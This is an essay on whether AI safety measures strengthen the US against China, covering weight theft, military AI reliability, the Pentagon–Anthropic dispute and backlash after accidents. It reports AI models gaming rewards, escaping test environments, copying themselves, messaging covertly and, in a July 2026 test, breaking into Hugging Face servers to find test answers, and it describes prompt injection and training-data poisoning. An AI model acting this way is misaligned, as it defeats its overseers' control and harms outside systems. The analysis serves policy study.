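Krishnan argues that Chinese progress has not mainly come from theft. The public evidence supports him if theft means stolen weights. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic attributed Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier to smuggled chips, overseas data centers and distillation. Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor the United States could control. Anthropic's commercial interests do not explain this emphasis, since they gave it just as much reason to blame stolen weights.

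The past may understate the risk of theft, though. A company that can cheaply copy a model's abilities by asking it questions has little need to steal the weights. As American companies close off distillation and foreign data centers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Theft also becomes more valuable if the newest models, which labs may use internally for months before release, do much of the work of building their successors.

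Know-how is harder to protect than weights because a company can keep a huge file of weights in a few places, while an engineer may be able to remember a new training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identified 44 ways to obtain such knowledge and noted that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Mathematical discoveries are a recent example. According to Faisal, the National Security Agency warned on December 2, 2026, that undisclosed findings by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption systems. A foreign spy who learned the central idea behind such a finding might not need to steal the model that produced it.

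American developers also publish research, as Abiri points out, and release some open-weight models, which nobody can protect once they are public. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, one of the models on the agencies' list of Moonshot's sources, is open-weight. Better security would therefore slow Chinese developers less than its supporters expect unless the labs also published less, which would deny that work to American researchers too.

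Secrecy can also slow a company's own research. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the company develops its most advanced AI, according to Constantin. Researchers who cannot discuss their work with colleagues may repeat experiments or miss a useful idea. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed most about measures like these, both about their cost and about whether they were necessary. Strict vetting could also discourage foreign applicants. Chhabra said the United States benefits enormously from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals, and the country could lose more from driving them away than from an occasional leak.

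### Whether security counts as safety

Even perfect protection of a model's weights does not keep the model from pursuing aims its developers did not intend, a problem called misalignment. Anthropic demonstrated this problem by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

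Security supports other safety measures because filters and monitoring work only while the developer controls the model. A thief can run stolen weights without either. That is a good reason to include security in a definition of safety, but the competitiveness argument for security does not extend to other safety measures. A senator who wants to keep American models out of Chinese hands has a reason to pay for guards, encryption and isolated networks, but that goal alone is not a reason to require tests for dangerous behavior.

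Outside safety testing can conflict with security. Testers need access to models, staff and internal records, and each person with access is another possible source of leaks. Anthropic rejected RAND's assessments, saying the reviewers had not seen its internal systems. A company that followed RAND's advice on limiting access would find it harder to show reviewers those systems.

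## Reliable AI for the military

The military reliability argument is that safety work makes commanders more willing to use AI. Even a model that the United States protects perfectly gives its armed forces no advantage if commanders don't use it. Thorough testing gives them a reason to trust a system and rely on it in operations, where its speed or accuracy helps them win. A system that fails in the field can kill friendly troops or start an unintended clash. Commanders may then switch it off, which can leave them worse off than if they had never planned around it.

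Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, made the established form of this argument in *AI Is Already at War* (2023). She wrote that the Pentagon must adopt "responsible AI" faster or risk losing its military superiority to China. In one of her examples, a trained model takes seconds or minutes to search drone video for tanks and mobile missiles, a task that used to take analysts thousands of hours. As such models become more accurate and trusted, she argued, American commanders could decide faster than an enemy can respond. But the Pentagon lacked the technical staff and testing methods to show that its AI was safe and secure, so she treated better testing as part of moving faster. Flournoy had advised two companies whose military AI the article praises, which gave her a motive to want faster purchases but little reason to want stricter tests.

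AI has since become part of ordinary operations. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI to help choose targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues in its *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. He writes that militaries need rules for AI "not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical" but because they want their weapons to work as intended.

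### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Classification errors in a weapon system can lead a military to attack its allies. The US Army's Patriot air defense system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down.

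The operator had less than ten seconds to react, according to *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The Army responded by putting launchers on standby, so that they would fire only after a person took a deliberate step. In early April another battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the system fired on its own. The two shootdowns killed three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

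Trust in the Patriot system collapsed quickly. When a Patriot radar locked on to allied pilots, they took evasive action and made frantic calls to have the lock broken, according to *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles*, in The National Interest. One American jet fired on a Patriot radar. After the second shootdown, the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Scharre considers this loss of trust even more damaging than the shootdowns.

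American Patriot batteries fired in 11 engagements and hit a ballistic missile in nine of them, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Two errors were still enough to sideline the system. The United States could tolerate this against Iraq, whose air force posed almost no threat. In a war over Taiwan, it could lose air bases if a main missile defense were sidelined in the first weeks.

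It is harder to show that more testing would have prevented the shootdowns. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with long experience of Patriot, blamed a complex mix of human and machine failures in *Patriot Wars*. The British concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had malfunctioned. Philip Coyle, who once ran the Pentagon's operational testing, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriot could not tell planes from missiles, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. A test could have revealed the weakness, but someone would still have had to change the rules in response.

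The operators also trusted Patriot too much, a mistake psychologists call automation bias, which is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. The pilots came to distrust the system more than they should have. Soldiers therefore need to learn from testing when to doubt a system, and telling them only that it has been approved could make automation bias worse.

The Patriot case is weak evidence about escalation, because the victims were allies. If a battery made the same mistake about a Chinese aircraft during a standoff, it could start a war, but this danger is plausible rather than documented. Scharre offers some evidence from cyberweapons. Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards kept it from damaging them. Russia's NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread far beyond Ukraine and caused $10 billion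 in damage.

### How language models fail in war

Engineers could at least trace what Patriot had done, because it followed fixed rules. A modern AI model learns its behavior from data, and nobody can fully predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's main system for finding objects in military imagery. Its early training images came mostly from Afghanistan and the Middle East. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Pentagon tried to use Maven to follow refugees, but it performed too poorly to be useful until its developers added images of Ukraine.

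Language models can also invent facts, such as a troop movement that no sensor recorded, and they tend to agree with the user. An analyst who already expects an attack might ask a model for signs of one and receive only the reports that fit. The analyst would then be more confident without being better informed. This may be more dangerous than an invented fact, since each report in the summary could be genuine, and checking them one by one wouldn't reveal that others were left out.

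An enemy can exploit these weaknesses. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a captured document or a web page, and the model follows them. An enemy without access to the model can still leave false information where the model is likely to find it. Someone with access to the training data could corrupt it so that the model consistently mistakes civilian vehicles, for example, for military ones. Because the model would be working as trained, it would not flag the error, and the operator would not notice it.

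Scharre also warns of misalignment. In tests, models have lied, manipulated files and tried to copy themselves. He compares this to an insider threat, a danger that armed forces already take seriously.

The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the output. ARI argues that this safeguard is weakest where AI is most useful, because people under time pressure check less. The group also cites targeting errors in the Iran war but does not show that AI caused them.

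### Testing before the contract

ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The developer would have to show that the system meets standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to supply a model card, a standard document that lists

- the training data and its known gaps
- the conditions in which testers have validated the system
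- the conditions in which its performance should get worse, and its known failures
- the uses for which nobody should field it.

Such a card might have warned officers that Maven had been trained on few images of Eastern Europe. The timing matters because the buyer has the most influence before signing a contract, and because many sources of failure, such as the training data, are hard to change once the system is in the field.

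A strict explainability standard would exclude every leading language model, since, as ARI itself says, neural networks are opaque because of how they work. A standard loose enough to admit them would mean little. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the armed forces would always be using old ones unless certification were quick.

ARI's other proposal is a law that gives a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react at once would be exempt. ARI cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, which found that people need at least about three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation and that their picture keeps improving until about seven. But ARI also says that a window of ten seconds or less made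 human control of Patriot meaningless. By that standard, five seconds would not have saved the Tornado, and the exemption might well cover Patriot, so certification looks like the more useful proposal.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 an AI company told the Pentagon that its model was not reliable enough for a particular military use, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these events in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

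American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

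Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare rested almost entirely on reliability. He thought Claude could not yet do it dependably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties and had little to do with winning a war. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave them three days to agree to provide Claude without limits. If they refused, he would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or subvert military systems, or treat Claude as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide it.

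Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally applied the label under two laws.

In its justification, the Pentagon used Anthropic's limits as evidence against the company as a supplier. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it. The government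 later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic and the Pentagon meant different things by reliability. Anthropic meant that Claude would do a task correctly, while the Pentagon meant that Claude would be available for any lawful task a commander chose. A commander needs both. The Pentagon had some reason to worry about availability, because in 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the military used a different version, where the two prohibitions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

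The courts have disagreed about the label. On August 27 the California court struck down one designation as baseless and unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the company's motives did not matter. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

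The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Samuel Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

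The case creates a problem for anyone trying to persuade the armed forces with arguments about reliability. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Safety advocates cite the same unpredictability as a reason to test and limit AI. Other suppliers may conclude that they should not voice their doubts. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

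Still, the Pentagon's main complaint was about who set the limit. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The kind of certification ARI proposes would avoid that objection, because the developer would report its test results and the government would decide what to forbid.

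### Whether the race lowers the standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, doubt that talk of a race can lead to reliable military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They point out that engineers already have a demanding safety tradition, which grew out of nuclear power during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran, helped develop its methods. Engineers estimated how likely a system was to kill people, and elected representatives and regulators decided how much risk was acceptable. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

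Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have adopted this tradition's vocabulary but not its thresholds. A company may say it has done "red-teaming" or written a "safety case" when nobody has specified what failure rate would be too high. The supposed race with China then serves as the reason to field the system anyway. They conclude that fielding such systems could put the United States at a disadvantage against China, because American defenses would be full of weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

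Khlaaf and Myers West reject thinking of AI as a race, but their conclusion is still a competitiveness argument for safety. Events in 2026 partly support them. In a January memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also classed obstacles in testing and evaluation as operational risks and set up a team that can waive any requirement not written into law. Supporters of certification therefore have a strong reason to want a statute. However, Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blamed AI developers for lowering the standard, whereas in the Anthropic dispute the developer asked for caution.

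Their standard also fits war less well than power plants. They refuse to judge AI against human performance because, they argue, machines fail in different and less predictable ways. But a battery commander with a missile on the way has no safe option, because holding back a system that makes mistakes can kill people too, as it would have if the Army had switched Patriot off before those nine interceptions.

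The best reply to demands for slow, thorough testing is that delay leaves soldiers doing dangerous work that a machine could do, such as searching a building for gunmen, and may give China time to field its own systems first. As an invented example, suppose a system would prevent five deaths a month. Six more months of testing would mean 30 more deaths. But suppose that without those tests, the system had a one in four chance of an accident that took it out of service for two years. It would then lose an average of six months of use. Testing that removed this risk would prevent as many deaths as the delay caused, not counting anyone the accident would have killed. If the risk were lower or the withdrawal shorter, the armed forces might do better to field the system early and watch it closely.

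None of this gives the United States an edge if China tests its systems just as well. Flournoy suspects that China may accept fewer ethical limits, especially on fully autonomous weapons. That could make its forces less reliable, but it could just as easily make them faster. Each side may also test less because it fears the other's speed, which is a form of the security dilemma.

Cutting tests may not save much time. Scharre says that slow purchasing, bureaucracy and military cultures that resist change hold back AI in the armed forces far more than ethics policies do. Flournoy complained in 2023 that a promising tool might have to wait for the 2025 budget. Congress could end that delay without reducing testing.

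## Preventing a disaster at home

Even a civilian AI accident could make the United States lose its lead over China. In this argument, an American AI system causes a disaster, the public stops trusting AI, politicians impose harsh rules, the industry stalls, and China overtakes it. If that sequence is likely enough, a rule that prevents the accident protects the American lead, even if it slows developers a little.

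Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Cole Salvador set out the argument in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, which Just Security published in March 2025. They compared AI with nuclear power, which many Americans welcomed in the early 1970s and most opposed a decade later. Their examples of AI disasters included hackers exploiting hidden flaws in AI-written software and amateurs using a model to build a biological weapon. They thought the slowdown after such a disaster could let China move ahead in both the economic and military uses of AI. They also expected a disaster to discredit the American approach to AI abroad, so other countries would look to European or Chinese rules instead.

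The argument is aimed at people who dislike regulation, because it treats regulation as the harm to avoid. Egan and Salvador want light oversight now so that Congress will not impose heavy rules later. They assume that rules written after a disaster would be excessive. If an accident revealed a real danger, strict rules might be the right response, and the months of delay they caused would not simply be wasted.

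### What CNAS would do

When Egan and Salvador were writing, the Trump administration was reportedly planning to fire 500 employees of the agency that houses the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. They wanted the government to keep those experts and continue testing advanced models. They also called for a central system for reporting AI incidents, like the one for cyber breaches, and for an agreement between government and companies on who would do what in a crisis.

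CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), which Egan wrote with two colleagues, turned these ideas into a longer program. It describes risk management as "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". The paper recommends that CAISI lead the government's work on AI risks and get enough money to do it, and that Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Officials would prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. They would also write contingency plans for particular kinds of disaster, rehearse them with companies, and review each serious incident. They would even work with adversaries on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen.

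Some of these measures would make an accident less likely, while others would make the reaction to it less damaging. A whistleblower might reveal a problem before it hurts anyone. If an accident happens anyway, a rehearsed plan gives officials a better option than banning whatever the public fears, and so could still protect the American lead.

The government would do most of the work, so the program should take little of developers' time. But it might not prevent much, because even if CAISI found that a model was dangerous, it would need a new law to stop a company from using or releasing the model.

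### The evidence from nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Egan and Salvador cite a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. They also write that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after the much deadlier Chernobyl disaster of 1986 than before it.

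This association doesn't show how far construction would have fallen without the accident, and in the United States the decline had already begun. Utilities' orders for new reactors peaked in 1973 and had almost stopped by 1978, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and building costs were rising. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the American industry never solved its own technological and economic problems. Some of the 72 percent therefore probably reflects trends that Three Mile Island did not cause.

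The opinion figures have a similar weakness. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, and nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. But those measurements are more than a decade apart, with the accident in the middle.

Still, Three Mile Island damaged the industry. The accident killed nobody and released little radiation into the atmosphere, according to a summary by Stanford University, but federal regulators tightened their requirements, which raised costs and lengthened construction. This is good evidence that an accident can lead to harsh rules, but weaker evidence that such rules can stall a healthy industry, because American nuclear power was already in trouble.

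The AI industry is growing very fast, and its investors have far more to lose from a halt than investors in nuclear power did. Utilities could burn coal instead of building reactors, but a company or an army that gave up AI would have no obvious substitute. The backlash against nuclear power was also mostly against civilian reactors, and the US Navy kept building nuclear submarines. After an AI disaster, the United States might likewise lose ground in commercial use while its armed forces kept using AI much as before.

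### Whether a backlash would stop at the border

An American accident would help China only if the backlash hurt the United States more than China. The 72 percent figure is for the whole world, so it doesn't show whether the country that had the accident suffered most. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany shut down all 17 of its nuclear plants, but China had 11 plants under construction when Origins described the state of the industry. The backlash spread to other countries, but it did less to stop China's government, which doesn't have to win elections.

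This pattern supports the fear that China would gain from an American disaster. However, the Chinese government has its own reasons to keep AI under tight control, as Baidu found in 2023, and an American disaster might frighten it too.

If a backlash can cross borders, an accident in China could also lead to harsh rules in the United States, and American safety rules would not prevent the accident. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), which CNAS also published in part, warned that Beijing's haste had invited disasters before and could do so again with AI. It attributed Chernobyl to a flawed reactor, operator mistakes and an authoritarian government's poor handling of the crisis.

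In the three years since, most known cases of AI escaping its developers' control have involved American companies. This may be due more to differences in disclosure than in safety. As KQED pointed out, Chinese developers' silence doesn't mean they have had no such cases. But American companies also build the most capable models, so they are likely to face the hardest control problems first.

The Chernobyl accident happened in the Soviet Union, but it damaged the nuclear industry in the West as well. An AI disaster in China could likewise hurt the American AI industry, so even Americans who expect the disaster to happen there have reason not to relax and wait for it.

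### How much delay prevention is worth

A simple calculation gives an idea of how strict a rule this argument can support. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an accident whose backlash would cost the United States 12 months of its lead, and a safety rule would halve that chance. The rule then saves an average of

(0.10 − 0.05) × 12 = 0.6 months,

or about 18 days. It pays for itself only if it delays American developers by less than that.

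The few days of delay implied by Alexander's cost estimate are easily worth it. Rules that add 10 percent to the price of a training run, and so cause two to four weeks of delay, might or might not be. Amodei's 60-day waiting period is clearly not worth it. Gould and Bostock estimated that it would cause 126 days of delay. To make up for that, it would have to reduce the chance of a backlash by about 35 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance is only 10 percent.

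The result also depends on how much the same accident would slow Chinese developers. If it delayed them by six months, the United States would lose only six months relative to them, and the rule would be worth nine days instead of 18. The effect of the rule is the least certain number, because nobody knows whether a given test halves the risk of a disaster or barely changes it. A test that reduced the risk from 10 to 9 percent would be worth less than four days.

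A rule that fails this calculation may still be a good one, because the formula includes only months of lead, not the deaths and injuries the rule would prevent. Most supporters of safety rules care more about preventing that harm than about the race.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 several AI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without any human directing them to. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had set up the test to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way onto it and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

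Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, though the company did not yet know whose. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help investigate. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, traced the attack to its models the next day, and disclosed this on July 21.

The harm was limited. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported no effect on its customers' data and called the episode a "warning shot". The breach didn't improve the models' scores.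 Many had already found the answers they needed but wrongly assumed the grader would require more.

Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, Egan and Ruby Scanlon responded in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). They asked for more research on making models pursue the goals people intend, government oversight of powerful models that companies use internally, mandatory incident reporting, and more money for CAISI. The agency gets about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets about $88 million.

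This accident was much smaller than the disasters Egan and Salvador described in 2025. But it happened at a leading American company and drew wide attention, and it is the closest thing yet to a test of their argument.

### Public opinion after the break-in

Trust in AI did not visibly collapse after the break-in, partly because Americans already distrusted AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely changed from March. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, even though agents had done so two months earlier.

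Support for regulation was also high beforehand. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported on July 13 that 89 percent of adults wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before companies deployed them, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. In September 86 percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The questions differ too much to measure a change, but support was already so high that it could not have risen much.

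Anger about AI did grow over a longer period. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 30 percent of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 percent in late 2024. Most of that period came before the break-in, so it is hard to say how much the incident contributed.

The incident may have mattered more as an example than as a shock, because it gave campaigners a true story to tell between AI's everyday harms and its speculative ones. A research firm tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one that worked with both. It began with familiar complaints such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with possible catastrophes.

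These polls are a problem for the argument that the United States must avoid an accident to keep the public's trust, because by 2026 the public had little trust left. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in October 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast. Data centers had also become a prominent issue in the midterm campaigns. Public hostility could slow American AI even without an accident, and rules that prevented accidents would do little about anger over jobs or data centers.

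### New rules in the states, but not in Congress

Within weeks, on August 3, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a group of 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show that it could control them. All 15 attorneys general were Republicans, according to Whitford (2026), in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) also said the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. The demand was not a court order, but it shows that anger about an AI accident can come from the party usually more hostile to regulation.

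California went further when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9 that set standards for independent AI auditors and require them to register with the state from 2029. A software trade group opposed the laws, but OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The clearest case of the accident leading to stricter rules came nine days later, when Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked this to alarm about rogue AI and noted that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

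Even so, states had been moving in this direction before July. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that by mid-June the Illinois legislature had passed a bill requiring independent audits of the leading AI companies' safety practices. The break-in probably sped up this trend. None of these measures is harsh in the sense Egan and Salvador feared, since an audit requirement does not stop a company from training or selling a model.

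Members of Congress responded to the accident with many proposals, but Congress passed no law. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, and Hawley held a hearing on whether companies should be liable when their agents attack someone.

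By mid-September, Congress had almost lost its chance to pass anything before the midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Three other senators, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that the main reason for those talks was an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears about AI. That resignation may have influenced the Senate more than the incident in which models hacked a company.

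One reason for the difference from 1979 is that nuclear power already had a federal regulator, which could tighten the requirements for reactors after Three Mile Island without waiting for Congress. No federal agency has comparable power over AI models. Companies have no federal duty to report incidents involving the models they use internally, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, and the government's framework for testing models is voluntary. Congress would therefore have to pass a law before a new accident could lead to harsh federal rules.

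President Trump was another obstacle. He rejected calls to slow AI development because he thought China would gain, and in late September he settled for a safety agreement with AI executives that he called "morally binding" (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*). Egan and Salvador give fear of China as the reason to prevent a backlash, and in 2026 that fear also helped restrain it. Voters put less weight on competing with China. In the October poll, slightly less than half called it a very important goal for the government, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

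### The effect on the industry and on China

The accident did slow OpenAI, but through the company's own decisions. OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and accepted slower research while it repaired its defenses. It later paused some training. Egan and Salvador's chain omits the possibility that an accident delays a developer whether or not anyone passes a law. Better containment before July would have prevented at least some of these delays. This supports the strong form of the competitiveness argument more directly than anything that happened in Washington.

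The rest of the American industry did not stall. Meta admitted that its models, like Anthropic's, had hacked real systems during tests, but both companies kept developing new models. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. By September the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, which suggests they did not expect regulation to ruin the industry. They may also have thought they could accept rules they had helped to write.

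China did not overtake the United States either. Moonshot had already announced Kimi K3 when OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the accident can't explain how close that model came to the American frontier. By November, Chinese developers were the ones delaying their flagship models, for reasons unrelated to the break-in.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* draws the opposite lesson from the accident, arguing that the country should expect such incidents and even welcome them. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected about 10 percent of the machines on the internet in 1988. Because the worm was an accident and its author was American, the government and industry could use it to prepare for deliberate attacks. On this view, small accidents make large ones less likely, and a policy of preventing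 every small one could leave the country worse prepared.

The argument depends on people learning from small accidents, and OpenAI had failed to do this only weeks earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May behavior was. They fixed the flaws they could see, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

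## Selling trusted AI abroad

The testing and reporting that prevent accidents might also win customers. According to the trusted-export argument, if independent experts test American AI systems and companies report their failures honestly, foreign governments and firms will trust American AI more than Chinese AI and choose it. They will then build their services around it, making it hard to switch suppliers later. The goal is for American AI to be the most widely used, so the United States could in principle achieve it without having the best models.

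Nguyen makes this case in *Assuring Intelligence*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can't tell how the system will handle an unusual patient. Independent testing makes the risk clear enough for an insurer to price it and for a board to defend the purchase. Nguyen's closest precedent is aviation, where foreign airlines adopted American safety standards because insurers and partners demanded them.

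China's mandatory assessment of generative AI gives companies a clear path to customers at home. But Nguyen argues that a European procurement officer can't justify a purchase with a certificate from the Chinese state. Nguyen therefore expects the market to split, with Chinese AI selling where price matters most and regulation is weak, and independently tested systems commanding higher prices in health care, finance, critical infrastructure and government. Nguyen also expects purchases over the next three years to create dependencies that last a generation.

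The United States has not built this system yet. No federal body tracks AI failures across industries. Independent researchers set up the AI Incident Database, which recorded more than 360 incidents in 2025. Nguyen wants a voluntary federal reporting scheme with legal protection for companies that use it, audits by the big accounting firms, and $50 million to $100 million a year for independent testing. Because none of this is in place, sales in 2026 can't show how well fully tested American AI would do abroad, though they can show whether buyers care about the things the argument assumes they do.

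Aviation may be too favorable a comparison, because an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified plane, while in most places a company can offer customers an untested chatbot. Where no law or insurer requires a test, the seller has to persuade the customer to pay for one.

The Stimson Center's January 2026 essay focuses more on trust at home. It argues that the country that uses AI most widely will win, and that Western workers and consumers will resist AI until outside experts test it and governments deal with lost jobs. The West would have a model of AI development that other countries want to follow only after those steps, according to the essay. It cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Polling by the UN Development Programme found the most trust in low-income countries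 and the least in rich ones.

These surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show whether a Brazilian bank would trust an American supplier more than a Chinese one. But they raise a problem for the argument, because China reached its high level of trust without the kind of independent testing Nguyen describes. The essay's explanation is that technology has visibly improved daily life there. If people in poorer countries already trust AI, a safety certificate may do little to change what they buy.

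### What "trusted" means in the export program

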